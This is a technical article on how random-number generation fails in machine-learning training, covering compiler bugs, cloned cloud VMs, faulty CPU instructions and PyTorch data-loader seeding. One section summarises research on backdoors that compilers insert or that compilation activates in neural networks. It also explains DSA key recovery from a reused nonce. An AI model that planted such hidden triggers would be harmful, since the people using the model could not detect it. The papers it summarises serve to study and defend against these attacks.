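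JAX therefore passes a key to every function that needs random numbers. With H as a function that scrambles a key k together with a count, the design notes define splitting a key and drawing n values from it as

split(k) = (H(k, 0), H(k, 1))

draw(k, n) = H(k, 1), H(k, 2), …, H(k, n)

In a training loop, the program splits its key in two at the start of each step, keeps one for later and passes the other to the compiled update. The key is an input, like the batch of data, so the compiled code receives a new one at each step. But the key becomes a constant again if a developer creates it from a fixed seed inside the compiled function.

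A more common mistake is to use one key twice, which gives the same random numbers twice. Splitting a key and also drawing from it can endanger secrecy too. H(k, 1) appears in both formulas, so under this simplified definition the program would output one of its new keys as a random number. Programs should use each key only once. JAX's reference pages list a separate function, clone, for programs that reuse a key on purpose.

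*JEP 28845* (jakevdp, 2025), a proposal to the JAX project, calls accidental key reuse a "silent trap" and suggests an optional generator that stores a base key and a counter. The generator mixes the two to make each new key, then adds one to the counter. The counter sits in a special memory cell that compiled code can read and update, so compilation doesn't freeze it. The drawback is that the order of the draws matters again, so replacing one layer of a network could change the random numbers in every later layer.

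TensorFlow takes a similar approach. According to TensorFlow's *Random number generation*, inside a traced function a generator follows the same rules as a variable, which compiled code can read and change. The function can use a generator created outside it, but can create one only during its first run. PyTorch's code now includes experimental random functions that take an explicit key, as in JAX.

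Explicit keys don't prevent errors in software built on top of them. Flax, a neural network library for JAX, derives its keys using counters. Flax's *Fix PRNG handling in `nn.jit` under `nn.scan`* explains that one of the library's functions changed these counters by running a trial evaluation before compilation. Once the inner functions were compiled, the counters no longer updated properly. The fix records how the first pass changes the counters and repeats that change on later passes. The developers call it a placeholder for a more permanent solution.

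### Different numbers from the same seed

In torch.compile, TorchDynamo records the graph and TorchInductor turns it into machine code. TorchInductor normally replaces PyTorch's random functions with its own so that it can generate a dropout mask in the same piece of code that applies it, instead of writing the mask to memory and reading it back. The replacements are also sound, but they produce different numbers from the same seed.

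Users don't always expect compiling a model to change its random numbers. In a thread on PyTorch's forum, *Torch.compile _softmax in MultiheadAttention does not return same value as eager*, a user compared the compiled and uncompiled versions of a network layer. All 25,600 outputs differed, by up to 0.43. The user had thought that fixing the seed would make the dropout repeat. Someone repeated the test with dropout switched off and found only ordinary rounding differences.

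The two versions had drawn different masks, but both were valid. The difference still makes testing harder, because the standard way to find a compiler fault is to compare a compiled run with an uncompiled one. TorchInductor therefore has a setting, fallback_random, that makes the compiled code use PyTorch's original random functions.

Turning on fallback_random doesn't guarantee identical results. In another thread, *Inconsistent Results with torch.compile on Identical Environments and GPUs*, a user reported that an image generator produced identical pictures on different machines until they compiled it, and that fallback_random didn't restore the match. Rounding is a plausible cause, because the model used 16-bit numbers and compiled code may group and order the arithmetic differently. In *Torch.compile drops the performance of validation*, a user's compiled model stopped improving on the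 test set, and the first two suggested remedies didn't help. The cause could have been a fault in an operation unrelated to random numbers.

Li and colleagues found a clearer fault involving PyTorch's function randn_like, which creates an array of Gaussian numbers with the same shape as an existing array. An array is non-contiguous when its elements do not lie in memory in their normal order, which often happens when a program swaps its rows and columns. When the existing array was non-contiguous and had more than 16 elements, the compiled model used a different random number generator from the uncompiled one.

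The threshold of 16 may come from how PyTorch generates Gaussian numbers on the CPU. It uses a fast routine for contiguous arrays of at least 16 elements and a slower one for other arrays. If the compiler changes an array's layout, the program may switch routines and get different numbers from the same generator state. PyTorch's developers had written a fix, which was awaiting approval when Li and colleagues published.

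The compiler also makes it harder to use a separate, secret generator for privacy noise. In *Using RNG Generator in torch.compile*, a user of PyTorch 2.8 found that passing their own generator to a random function interrupted the compiled graph. PyTorch ran that part uncompiled, which was slower but still correct. After reading the code, the user concluded that compiled functions supported only the global seed. To regain the speed, a developer might move the noise back to the shared generator, where its seed is harder to keep secret.

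### Compilers that delete the seed

Compilers also remove operations whose results the program never uses, which is called dead code elimination. The command that sets PyTorch's seed, torch.manual_seed, is easily removed by mistake because it changes the generator's state instead of supplying a value to the next calculation. Li and colleagues studied bugs in which torch.compile deleted operations of this kind, including the seeding command. The program then continued from whatever state the generator already had. In ordinary training this mainly harms reproducibility, but a program that sets a fresh secret seed before adding privacy noise would lose the protection of that seed.

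C compilers were breaking random numbers long before machine learning compilers existed. *Undefined Behavior* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2012) describes a seeding function in the FreeBSD operating system that combined the time, the process number and a variable that the programmer had deliberately left without a value, so that leftover data in memory would add some unpredictability. But reading such a variable is undefined behaviour in C, which means the language places no requirements on the result. The Clang compiler used this freedom to discard the whole calculation, including the time and the process number.

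A person, not a compiler, caused the best-known failure of this kind. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed code from Debian's copy of the encryption library OpenSSL after a checking tool warned about uninitialised memory. That code also mixed the real entropy into the random number generator. Without it, the generator's only varying input was the process number, which had at most 32,768 values on a typical system. For nearly two years, Debian and related systems created encryption keys that an attacker could list in advance. The keys looked and worked normally, and the fault became public only in May 2008.

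### How common are silent compiler errors?

Several 2026 studies counted faults in machine learning compilers, but none counted random-number faults separately, and they measured different things. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers only TorchDynamo, and *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's testing of XLA on TPUs.

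| Study | Scope | Faults or reports | Silent wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | High-priority PyTorch reports, April 2024 to April 2025 | 296 | 57, all in torch.compile |
| Yuan and colleagues | Fixed TorchDynamo bugs, June 2024 to June 2025 | 123 | 28 |
| Ge and colleagues | New bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore | 117 | At least 35 |
| Cano and colleagues | Resolved bugs in XLA on TPUs | More than 142 | The vast majority |

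Wrong outputs from torch.compile make up 19.2% of PyTorch's high-priority issues, a figure that comes from the 57 reports. This is a share of urgent bug reports, not of compiled models. The silent shares in the table also can't be compared directly. In TorchDynamo, 88 of the 123 bugs were crashes, but Yuan and colleagues note that crashes are easier to detect and report. Google's figure is skewed towards silent errors because the team deliberately steered its AI agents towards them.

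The best evidence on random number generators comes from the bugs that Li and colleagues found themselves. Their tool, AlignGuard, uses a language model to alter existing tests for torch.compile so that they resemble past bugs. It found 23 new silent errors, and PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them. In three of them, compiled and uncompiled code used their generators inconsistently. The true share may be higher, because the researchers told the language model to avoid randomness that could make test results vary.

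The usual tests also miss frozen random numbers. Li and colleagues tried five existing testing tools on 77 known bugs. Together the tools found 26, but none of the 15 bugs in recording or reusing the graph, the stages at which random numbers freeze. Most such tools run the compiled model once and compare it with the uncompiled one. A frozen random number passes that test because the first call is correct.

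Ge and colleagues built Rondo, a tool that runs each series of calls in three ways: without compilation, with the compiler's memory cleared before every call, and with that memory kept. If a call gives a wrong answer only when the compiler keeps its memory, the fault lies in what the compiler stored. For random operations, Rondo starts the runs from the same generator state and compares both the results and the final generator states.

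Of the 117 bugs the tool found, 35 depended on the compiler's memory, 22 of them in PyTorch. The examples Ge and colleagues give involve other kinds of state. In one, two functions had the same structure but different operations, and PyTorch used the same compiled code for both, so the second function carried out the first one's calculation. The frozen shuffle came from a separate set of 26 public reports they studied before building the tool. In 17 of them, the compiler reused code whose conditions no longer held. In the other nine, the code was still valid but the compiler used old values or structures in it.

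Bugs in Google's XLA compiler have slipped past heavy testing. XLA has nearly 200,000 test cases, and running all of them on every type of hardware takes more than a million executions. Cano and colleagues still resolved more than 142 bugs and had another 103 fixes under review. One bug cut a customer's evaluation scores by a factor of 100 after a compiler update. Another made a search system lose about 30% of its top results. Their breakdown of the causes consists mainly of errors in arithmetic, indexing and memory handling, and it has no category for random numbers.

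An XLA fault once affected random choices in a widely used product. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one at random, often from a shortlist of the most likely. Anthropic (2025), in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, reported that a fault in XLA on TPUs sometimes produced a wrong shortlist, which could leave out the most likely token. The random number generator itself worked correctly. The fault was hard to reproduce because it occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It affected inference, the use of a finished model, but not training.

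### Compilers as a weapon

An attacker who controls a compiler could deliberately freeze or replace a model's random numbers, or could attack the model more directly. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built a compiler that adds a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal in the input. The compiler inserts operations that check each input for the signal and replace the model's answer if they find it. The backdoor exists only in the compiled program, so checking the developer's training data, code and original weights does not reveal it.

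*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can backdoor a model without tampering with the compiler. Compiled and uncompiled models give slightly different results because of rounding. The researchers built models in which these differences activate a backdoor, so the secret signal has no effect until someone compiles the model. They tested six models with three compilers on two types of hardware, and the backdoor worked on every input that carried the signal. They also searched 100 popular models from the sharing site Hugging Face that nobody had prepared for an attack, and in 31 of them found inputs for which compilation changed the model's answer.

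Both attacks change what the finished model computes. Neither requires predicting, choosing or altering a random number, so a perfect generator would not stop them.

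## How can a cloud machine supply repeated or predictable random numbers?

A sound library and a correct compiler still depend on the machine that runs them. Developers often rent this machine from a cloud provider as a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server (the host) with others. *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, a 2010 study of encryption on virtual machines by Ristenpart and Yilek, distinguishes four kinds of bad random numbers, all of which a cloud machine can produce.

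| Kind | What goes wrong | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reused | A program receives numbers that it or a copy of it has already used | Two machines start from one snapshot |
| Predictable | An outsider can work out the numbers | The machine has too little entropy, or its chip returns zeros |
| Exposed | The numbers are good, but an outsider learns them | The chip leaks them, or a seller keeps a copy |
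| Chosen | An attacker picks the numbers | A dishonest seller supplies them |

The studies and bug reports below cover browsers, web servers, operating systems and processors. None involves a damaged training run, so their implications for training are inferred.

### Two machines from one snapshot

Cloud providers use snapshots because programs start slowly. Modal, a company that rents out GPUs, reports in its *Memory Snapshots* documentation that loading PyTorch can take more than 20,000 file operations. Restoring a snapshot skips this work, and Modal says its customers' programs often start 3 to 10 times faster. Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the same technique in Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs. Copies restored from the same snapshot start with the same memory and even the same processor register values.

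Ristenpart and Yilek were the first to show that this endangers real software. They took a snapshot of a virtual machine with a browser open, restored the snapshot and visited a secure website, then restored it again and visited a different one. To set up each encrypted connection, the browser generated a secret number and sent it to the site. Firefox sent both sites the same number in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux, so either site could have decrypted the user's traffic with the other. The numbers differed only if the user moved the mouse enough to trigger 100 events, because Firefox then added new entropy to its generator. Chrome on Linux repeated its number only if the user had visited a secure site before the snapshot.

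The researchers also extracted the secret signing key of an Apache web server, using a well-known weakness of the signature method DSA. To sign a message with hash h, the server picks a random number k, computes a value r from it, and then computes

s = (h + x·r) / k

where x is the secret key and all arithmetic is modulo a public prime number. If two restored copies of the server use the same k for different messages, r is also the same, and an outsider who sees both signatures can solve for the secrets:

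k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

x = (s₁·k − h₁) / r

A repeated k is enough for the attack to succeed, even if the attacker can't predict it. Repeated privacy noise has a similar weakness, since subtracting one noisy result from another cancels the noise they share.

In 2014, *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG*, by Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues, showed that fetching new random numbers from the operating system just before using them did not solve this problem on the Linux of the time. The researchers recorded every input to and output from the kernel's generator on machines without a hardware random number source. In some cases, /dev/urandom produced exactly the same sequence each time they restored a snapshot.

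The cause was how Linux counted entropy. New events went into an input pool, while /dev/urandom drew on a separate output pool. The kernel moved fresh data from the input pool to the output pool only when the output pool's count was too low for the request and the input pool's count had reached 192 bits. It added one bit to the input pool's count for every 64 interrupts (signals from devices), or after a second if fewer arrived. If the count started at zero and only interrupts raised it, a machine with one processor core would need up to 192 × 64 = 12,288 interrupts before any fresh data reached the output pool. Everspaugh and colleagues sent the restored machine artificial interrupts to speed this up, but it still took at least a few seconds.

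### How Linux learns that it is a copy

Current systems notify a virtual machine's kernel when the machine has been restored. As UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies, the host gives each virtual machine a random 128-bit number, the virtual machine generation identifier (VMGenID), and changes this number whenever it clones the machine or returns it to an earlier state. Since version 5.18, Linux has reseeded its random number generator when the identifier changes. The notice takes a moment to arrive, and AWS's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024), a set of conference slides, calls the mechanism "slightly racy" because a program that requests random numbers immediately after restoration may get them before the kernel has reseeded.

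Reseeding the kernel doesn't change numbers that a program has already fetched from it. A library's own generator keeps its state in the program's memory, and the kernel leaves that state unchanged because it can't identify which bytes hold it. Chalios (2022), another AWS engineer, points out in the talk *#snapsafe* that the kernel's generator gets a new seed after cloning but all the others remain identical. *Entropy for Clones*, the guidance for Firecracker, AWS's open-source software for small virtual machines, likewise promises protection only for random numbers that come directly from the kernel.

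Suppose a program loads NumPy, which seeds its own random number generator. Let the seed be 42 so the numbers are easy to check. The provider then takes a snapshot and restores it as two workers, each of which must pick four examples from a dataset of 1,000. A worker picks an example by multiplying a random fraction by 1,000 and rounding down.

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel's generator | New seed | A different new seed |
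| NumPy's Mersenne Twister | Seed 42, nothing drawn yet | Seed 42, nothing drawn yet |
| Next four fractions | 0.37454, 0.95071, 0.73199, 0.59866 | 0.37454, 0.95071, 0.73199, 0.59866 |
| Examples chosen | 374, 950, 731, 598 | 374, 950, 731, 598 |

If the workers start with the same weights, they compute the same gradient g. Averaging the two gives (g + g)/2 = g, so the second worker adds nothing. The developer pays to process eight examples per batch but trains on only four distinct ones, and no error message appears.

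Many distributed training programs would avoid this problem because they deliberately shuffle the data with one shared seed and give each worker a different slice. The workers would still apply the same dropout masks and make the same random changes to their images, unless the program also mixed each worker's number into its seed.

Repeated experiments are more vulnerable to duplicated random numbers. Modal's *Snapshots* lists large-scale experiments that start from the same state as one use for snapshots of the company's isolated test environments. A researcher who restored one snapshot ten times to measure run-to-run variation could get the same random choices in all ten runs and conclude that the method was very stable.

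GPU snapshots extend the problem to the graphics card. Modal's version, which is still an early test feature, saves the GPU's memory along with the main memory. Modal recommends running the model a few times before taking the snapshot, which can create and seed generators that the program would otherwise create after the snapshot. A program needs only two or three snapshots for each type of GPU, so hundreds of machines may share a few starting states. Modal warns that a randomly initialised value in a snapshot will be identical after every restore. Large training runs are unlikely to use the feature for now, because it generally fails with programs that use more than one GPU.

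### Reseeding after restoration

The remedy is to reseed every generator after restoration. AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises customers to generate random values only after the new machine has started. To replace any values generated earlier, customers can write a hook, which is code that AWS runs at that point. AWS also supplies a modified version of the encryption library OpenSSL that is safe to use with snapshots.

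For a training program, the hook would fetch a new seed from the operating system and pass it to each generator in use, including those of Python and NumPy. Using a fixed seed such as 42 would make all the copies produce the same random numbers again.

*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, a 2021 paper that Brooker cites as joint work, proposes a more automatic solution. A program could mark the parts of its memory that hold secrets, and the system would erase them when it suspended the machine. A library that kept its generator state there would detect the blank memory after restoration and get a new seed. The library's developers would have to add this behaviour, and it could interfere with resuming an interrupted run, because a machine that resumes alone should keep its old state and only additional copies need a new one.

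### Too little entropy at startup

When a machine starts normally instead of from a snapshot, its first random numbers may be guessable because its kernel has recorded few unpredictable events. To reduce this risk, Linux saves some random data to a file at shutdown and mixes it in at the next start. But cloud providers often start many machines from the same disk image and discard changes afterwards, so all the machines read the same file.

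Everspaugh and colleagues confirmed that the first output of /dev/urandom after startup was vulnerable, as was the first output of a separate generator that the kernel used for its own security. Later outputs seemed infeasible to predict, because the kernel reads the processor's cycle counter at each event, and this supplied plenty of uncertainty once the machine had started. Many experts had expected virtual servers to remain short of entropy, since these servers have no keyboard or mouse and the host often delivers interrupts in groups.

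On modern Linux, the getrandom function waits until the kernel has counted 256 bits of entropy. Reading /dev/urandom, as PyTorch does for its CPU seed, may not wait. If the kernel had only 20 bits of real uncertainty at that point, PyTorch's 64-bit seed would still have only about a million possible values, and searching them at the speed Mächtle and colleagues achieved would take two seconds.

A training job is unlikely to request its seed that early. The machine must first start its services, load the graphics drivers and carry out those thousands of file operations to load PyTorch. Many of these steps produce events whose timing the kernel can use. The risk is greater for small devices and for stripped-down machines that choose a seed as soon as they start.

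### A processor that returns zeros

The kernel often gets most of its early entropy from the processor. A correct 32-bit RDSEED instruction should return zero about once in 4.3 billion tries. In *x86/amd*, a change to Linux proposed in October 2025, Price (2025) reported that the faulty RDSEED in AMD's Zen 5 chips could return zero more than 10% of the time. Price reproduced the fault by running two threads on each core, one requesting random numbers and the other helping to fill and use about 90% of the machine's memory.

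The fault probably did not harm the Linux kernel. Donenfeld calculated that the kernel would request 768 bits from RDSEED before giving out its first random numbers. Losing a tenth of them would leave about 690, well over the 256 it needs, even with no other source of randomness. AMD later found that the fault affected only the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction, and a 64-bit Linux kernel uses the 64-bit form.

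Programs that call RDSEED directly have less protection. A 32-bit seed that is zero 10% of the time has only −log₂(0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits of min-entropy.

PyTorch's default GPU seed might have been affected. PyTorch builds the seed from two 32-bit values supplied by the C++ standard library, and the GNU version of that library can take them directly from RDSEED instead of from the kernel. PyTorch keeps 21 bits of the first value and all 32 of the second. Under the load in Price's test, the second value would be zero about one time in ten, leaving 2²¹, or about two million, possible seeds. At the earlier search speed, trying them all would take about four seconds instead of centuries. This is a calculation from the software's design, not an observed failure.

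AMD advised programs to use the 64-bit form, or to treat zero as a failure and try again. Linux merged a kernel fix, *x86/CPU/AMD* (Price, 2025), on 28 October 2025. AMD released corrected microcode, the low-level code inside the chip, for its main server line from late October, followed by fixes for desktop and laptop chips in November and December. Customers who rent a machine can't install microcode and must rely on the provider to do it. Debian's *CVE-2025-62626* marks the fix as ignored for two releases of that operating system, citing a problematic update.

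The Zen 5 fault was easy to see because zeros stand out. RDRAND, a related instruction, returns the output of a generator inside the chip, seeded from the chip's physical source. Donenfeld pointed out that if part of that seed had been zeros, the output would still have looked random and probably nobody would have noticed. Seven months before Price's report, *x86/rdrand* (Paulyshka, 2025) described a similar fault in an older AMD chip, on which RDRAND worked but RDSEED returned FF, a byte of all ones.

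A chip can also leak good random numbers. In 2020 researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam disclosed CrossTalk, a flaw in many Intel processors. The cores shared a small buffer that held recent results of RDRAND and RDSEED, and a program on one core could read numbers intended for another. Intel issued a microcode update to prevent this. On an unpatched cloud server, one customer might have learned numbers that the chip gave another. That would expose a seed taken straight from the chip, but it would expose a seed from the kernel only if the attacker also knew the other inputs the kernel had mixed in.

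### When the host is the opponent

The host of an ordinary virtual machine can read all of the virtual machine's memory, including the model's weights and the state of every random number generator, so it doesn't need to guess the random numbers. Confidential virtual machines remove this access by having the processor encrypt their memory, using technologies such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV. This is meant to let customers process secret data on a server they don't trust.

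But the host still controls the virtual disks, the network and the timing of interrupts, from which the kernel normally gathers entropy. In January 2024, Shutemov described the problem to other Linux developers in *Randomness on confidential computing platforms*. RDRAND and RDSEED are the only sources the host can't observe. According to Intel's manual, both can fail if enough cores request numbers at once, so a hostile host might overload them on purpose. Linux would then fall back on sources the host can watch or control.

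Shutemov proposed that confidential machines keep requesting a random number until the chip delivered one. A successful attack would then freeze the machine, which confidential machines aren't designed to prevent, instead of giving it weak random numbers. Hansen, another Intel engineer, preferred to log a warning. He considered the danger too theoretical, since it required an unproven attack, badly written software and a hardware state that might be unreachable. Their colleague Reshetova replied that a warning would achieve little. A program that requests random numbers from the kernel always gets some, can't detect whether they are weak, and is unlikely to check the system's logs.

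Stopping the machine whenever RDRAND failed was also risky. In the discussion of *x86/random* (Shutemov, 2024), Donenfeld pointed out that any program can call RDRAND without special permission. If heavy use could make it fail, an ordinary user could crash the whole machine.

The developers settled on a check at startup, before any ordinary program runs. *x86/coco* (Donenfeld, 2024) requires a confidential machine with an Intel or AMD processor to get 256 bits from RDRAND at that point, and the machine stops if it can't. Linux adopted the rule in April 2024. Getting these bits once is enough because the kernel hashes its inputs together, so the host's inputs can't cancel out 256 secret bits.

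The check can detect a chip that reports failure, but not one that reports success and returns bad numbers, as Zen 5 chips did with RDSEED. The customer must also trust the chip maker completely, because the chip is the machine's only source of random numbers that the host can't see.

A company might use a confidential machine to train on medical records or to hide its model from the cloud provider. If the provider could predict the kernel's random output, it could work out the library's seed and any privacy noise. It would probably attack the encryption keys first, since those could give it the data and the finished model directly.

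### Buying random numbers

Customers who distrust their machine's random numbers can buy a device that generates them or a service that delivers them over the internet. Some sellers offer quantum random number generators, which measure events that nobody can predict, according to quantum physics, such as which of two detectors a particle of light will reach. *Implementation Guidelines for Quantum Random Number Generators* (TR 104 171), published by the European standards body ETSI in March 2026, warns that a quantum source can produce perfectly balanced bits that an attacker can still partly predict.

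ETSI explains this with an idealised device that measures a quantum system with two possible results. A fraction η of the system's state is noise, which the buyer should assume an attacker may control. Zero and one remain equally likely whatever the value of η, so the output passes tests for balance. But from the attacker's point of view, each bit has a min-entropy of only

H = 1 − 2·log₂(√(1 − η/2) + √(η/2))

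Without noise, each result has one bit of min-entropy. With 10% noise, it has about 0.48 bits, so the attacker can guess it correctly 72% of the time. If the measuring equipment is equally noisy, the min-entropy falls to zero once the noise level η reaches about 29%, and the attacker can predict every result.

A device therefore needs a randomness extractor, which compresses the raw bits into a shorter, more secure sequence. For one common type, ETSI gives the maximum output length as

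m ≤ H − 2·log₂(1/ε)

where H is now the min-entropy of the whole raw sequence and ε limits how far the output may differ from perfect randomness. Take 1,000 raw bits from the device with 10% noise, with a total min-entropy of about 478 bits. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁴, the extractor must give up another 128 bits and can output at most 350. A manufacturer who ignored the noise would assume 1,000 bits of min-entropy and output far too many.

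Most training, like numerical simulation, needs only random numbers with good statistical properties, so it doesn't need this protection. ETSI notes that even its fully predictable example would suit simulations perfectly. Quantum random numbers could matter for noise added for privacy, but a good conventional source provides enough entropy to seed a cryptographically secure generator.

Quantum devices are also too slow to supply every number directly. ETSI puts their output at hundreds of megabits a second. At 500 megabits a second, producing the 90 terabytes of random data that Garfinkel and Leclerc estimated for the US census would take about 17 days. In practice, the device supplies a seed and an ordinary generator produces the numbers from it, so the generator's weaknesses remain. PyTorch's CPU generator, for example, would use only 32 bits of even a perfect quantum seed.

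For regulated or high-security uses, ETSI recommends five layers of protection, which it calls entropy zero trust:

1. The source uses a quantum process whose physics others can verify.
2. The device checks its output at least once a second for bias, drift or failure, and can isolate a faulty source or switch to a backup.
3. Secure hardware confirms that the device runs genuine software and blocks a return to older, vulnerable versions.
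4. The numbers travel to the application through authenticated channels that leave a record.
5. Customers who share a device get separate memory and separate logs.

ETSI also wants devices to sign their output, so that a buyer can trace it to a particular source, and to record when and with which software they produced it. These measures work better against faults and tampering than against a dishonest seller, because a signature can't show that the seller deleted its copy or sold the number only once.

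The buyer can reduce this risk by hashing the purchased numbers together with local ones, as Linux does with its inputs. The result is unpredictable as long as either source is good and secret. But a service that delivers over the internet can't fully protect a machine with no good randomness of its own, because the machine needs unpredictable numbers to set up the encrypted connection. If it repeats those numbers, as Firefox did after a snapshot, an eavesdropper may be able to read the new seed as it arrives.

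## How much does faulty randomness harm training when nobody is attacking?

A program can repeat random numbers even without a compiler fault or a restored snapshot. The best-known case occurred in ordinary PyTorch programs on single machines. Many developers missed it because their models still trained.

### Four workers with one list of random numbers

PyTorch's data loader can start several worker processes to prepare batches in parallel, because a graphics card can often process images faster than one program can load and alter them. On Linux, it normally creates the workers with fork, a system call that copies the parent process (*torch.utils.data*, 2025). The copy includes the state of NumPy's global random number generator. PyTorch gave each worker a different seed for its own generator but left NumPy's alone, so workers that used NumPy to augment images all made the same random changes.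 In the forum thread *Random seed is reset inside DataLoader*, a user printed the output of two workers, and both had drawn 68669, 230721, 801136 and 274196.

The problem became widely known in April 2021 through a Reddit post by Tanel Pärnamaa. According to the blog post *the quest for prng*, Pärnamaa analysed thousands of PyTorch projects that defined their own datasets and concluded that the vast majority had the problem. This count doesn't measure how much accuracy the affected projects lost.

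Suppose four workers each rotate 250 of 1,000 images by random angles. All four draw the same 250 angles, so the 1,000 images get only 250 different angles. PyTorch normally starts new workers for every pass through the data, and these copy the parent's NumPy state again. The second pass therefore repeats the angles of the first, unless the main program has used NumPy's generator in the meantime.

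| Setting | Distinct angles in one pass | Distinct angles in ten passes | Distinct angles per image in ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker has its own sequence | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Copied state, images reshuffled | 250 | 250 | About 9.8 |
| Copied state, images in fixed order | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| Copied state, images reshuffled, workers kept alive between passes | 250 | 2,500 | 10 |

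In the second row the program loses 97.5% of its angles, yet each image loses almost nothing. PyTorch shuffles the images in the main process with its own generator, so an image usually lands at a different place in the list of angles on each pass. The expected number of different angles per image is

250 · (1 − (249/250)¹⁰) ≈ 9.8

After 100 passes, an image would have appeared at about 83 different angles instead of 100. The fault is much worse without shuffling, because each image gets the same angle on every pass and the model trains on one fixed, altered copy of the dataset. It also matters more when each augmentation combines many random choices, such as a crop, a colour shift and a blur, because 250 combinations cover those possibilities much less well than 250 angles cover a circle.

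Duplicated numbers could do more damage in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts. Some methods for language models sample several answers to each question and strengthen those that score above the group's average. The update for answer i is proportional to

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is its score and r̄ is the average. If eight samplers start from the same seed, they can write the same answer eight times. Every Aᵢ is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. A developer who logs only the average score would see slow learning, which has many other possible causes.

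### What the PyTorch fix covers

PyTorch's developers at first treated the duplicated NumPy numbers as a documented "gotcha", and *the quest for prng* argues that the behaviour is a feature. Fork is supposed to copy everything, after all. But the developers later made each worker seed NumPy's global generator automatically. PyTorch's *[DataLoader] Add `generate_state` for NumPy seeding* describes one complication. The simplest option was to give NumPy the same seed as Python's own random module, but both use the Mersenne Twister, and the developers feared that the two would produce identical sequences. They instead derive a separate seed of four 32-bit numbers for NumPy. (For a plain whole number the fear was unfounded, because the libraries expand it differently. The seed 42 gives 0.374 in NumPy and 0.639 in Python.)

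The fix doesn't cover every generator. NumPy lets programs create separate Generator objects, and PyTorch tells users to seed those themselves. If a dataset creates such an object before the workers start, fork copies its state into all of them, and they again draw the same random numbers. PyTorch's recommended sample code doesn't prevent this, because it seeds only Python's generator and NumPy's global one.

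Developers can also undo the fix by accident. PyTorch lets them supply a function that runs in each new worker after the automatic seeding. If this function sets NumPy's seed to 42, all the workers produce the same random numbers again. If it uses the worker's number as the seed, each worker gets a different sequence but repeats it on every pass through the data.

Workers that run as threads instead of processes have the opposite problem, because threads share memory and therefore use the same global generator. PyTorch's *torch.random* (2019) now includes a function that gives each thread its own generator, but the developer has to call it and pass the generator to every random operation.

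### Weak, standard and quantum generators

The duplicated numbers came from a good generator that several workers used in the same state. A generator can also be poor itself, producing patterns that a statistical test can detect. Antunes (2025), in *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results*, tested whether a generator's quality affects results by running the same programs 30 times with each of seven generators.

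The weakest was a linear congruential generator, which multiplies its last value by a constant, may add another constant, and keeps the remainder after a division. This one used

xₖ₊₁ = 65539 · xₖ mod 2³¹

It is a notorious generator from the 1960s called RANDU. Its flaw follows from the choice of multiplier. Since 65539 = 2¹⁶ + 3, its square is 2³² + 6 · 2¹⁶ + 9, which leaves the same remainder as 6 · 65539 − 9. Two steps of the generator therefore give

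xₖ₊₂ = 6xₖ₊₁ − 9xₖ mod 2³¹

Each number is a simple combination of the two before it, so triples of successive numbers, plotted as points in a cube, all fall on just 15 parallel planes.

Antunes measured the quality of random number generators with TestU01, a collection of statistical tests whose harder levels are called Crush and BigCrush. Two of the training tasks were recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and balancing a simulated pole on a cart (CartPole), where an agent earns one point per step, up to 500.

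| Generator | Tests failed | Digits, NumPy program | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak congruential (RANDU) | 125 of 144 in Crush | 94.42% | 9.37 |
| Middling congruential | 21 in Crush | About 97.4–97.5% | About 72 |
| Good congruential | 5 in Crush, 7 in BigCrush | About 97.4–97.5% | About 72 |
| Mersenne Twister | 2 in BigCrush | About 97.4–97.5% | 285–328 |
| PCG, Philox | None known | About 97.4–97.5% | 285–328 |
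| The C language's rand() | Not given | About 97.4–97.5% | 285–328 |

On the digits, RANDU more than doubled the error rate, from about 2.5% to 5.6%. This increase of about three percentage points is far more than different seeds alone would cause. It is more than six times the standard deviation between runs with the same generator, which I calculate from Antunes' published statistics to be about 0.47 points. The other six generators differed by at most about 0.1 points, which is within the noise for 30 runs per generator.

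A second digit program, written in C++, showed no significant effect, but its runs varied too much for this to be good evidence of tolerance. Average accuracy ranged from 79.47% to 86.68% across the generators, and even this seven-point range wasn't significant, so a three-point loss would have been hard to detect.

There is reason to doubt Antunes's interpretation of the dramatic CartPole results as sensitivity to statistical quality. The good congruential generator fails only a few more tests than the Mersenne Twister, yet its agents earned about a quarter of the reward. The three congruential generators were the only low scorers, so a fault in how the program seeded them or converted their output would also explain the pattern. RANDU's score of 9.37 also suggests such a fault, because its agents may hardly have varied their actions. In the standard version of the task, an agent that always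 pushes in the same direction lasts about nine steps, while one that pushes at random lasts about 20.

Heese, Wolter and colleagues (2021), in *On the effects of biased quantum random numbers*, found no harm from a generator that also did very badly on the usual statistical tests, failing 144 of 162. They took random bits from an IBM quantum computer whose imperfect hardware returned zero 51.1% of the time. They used these bits only for initial weights, and compared them with unbiased quantum numbers, PyTorch's own generator, and PyTorch's generator with the same bias added. They trained a small image classifier on the MNIST digits and another type of network on two artificial memory tasks, with 31 runs for each combination.

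None of the 18 comparisons between generators showed a significant difference. The lowest p-value was 0.058, which is unremarkable among that many comparisons.

The bias probably did so little because it barely changes the distribution of the initial weights. The method draws each weight uniformly from −a to a. If each bit has a 48.9% chance of being 1 instead of 50%, the average weight moves from 0 to about −0.022a, while the standard deviation stays at about 0.577a. The weights still differ from one another and are the right size, which is most of what initialisation needs.

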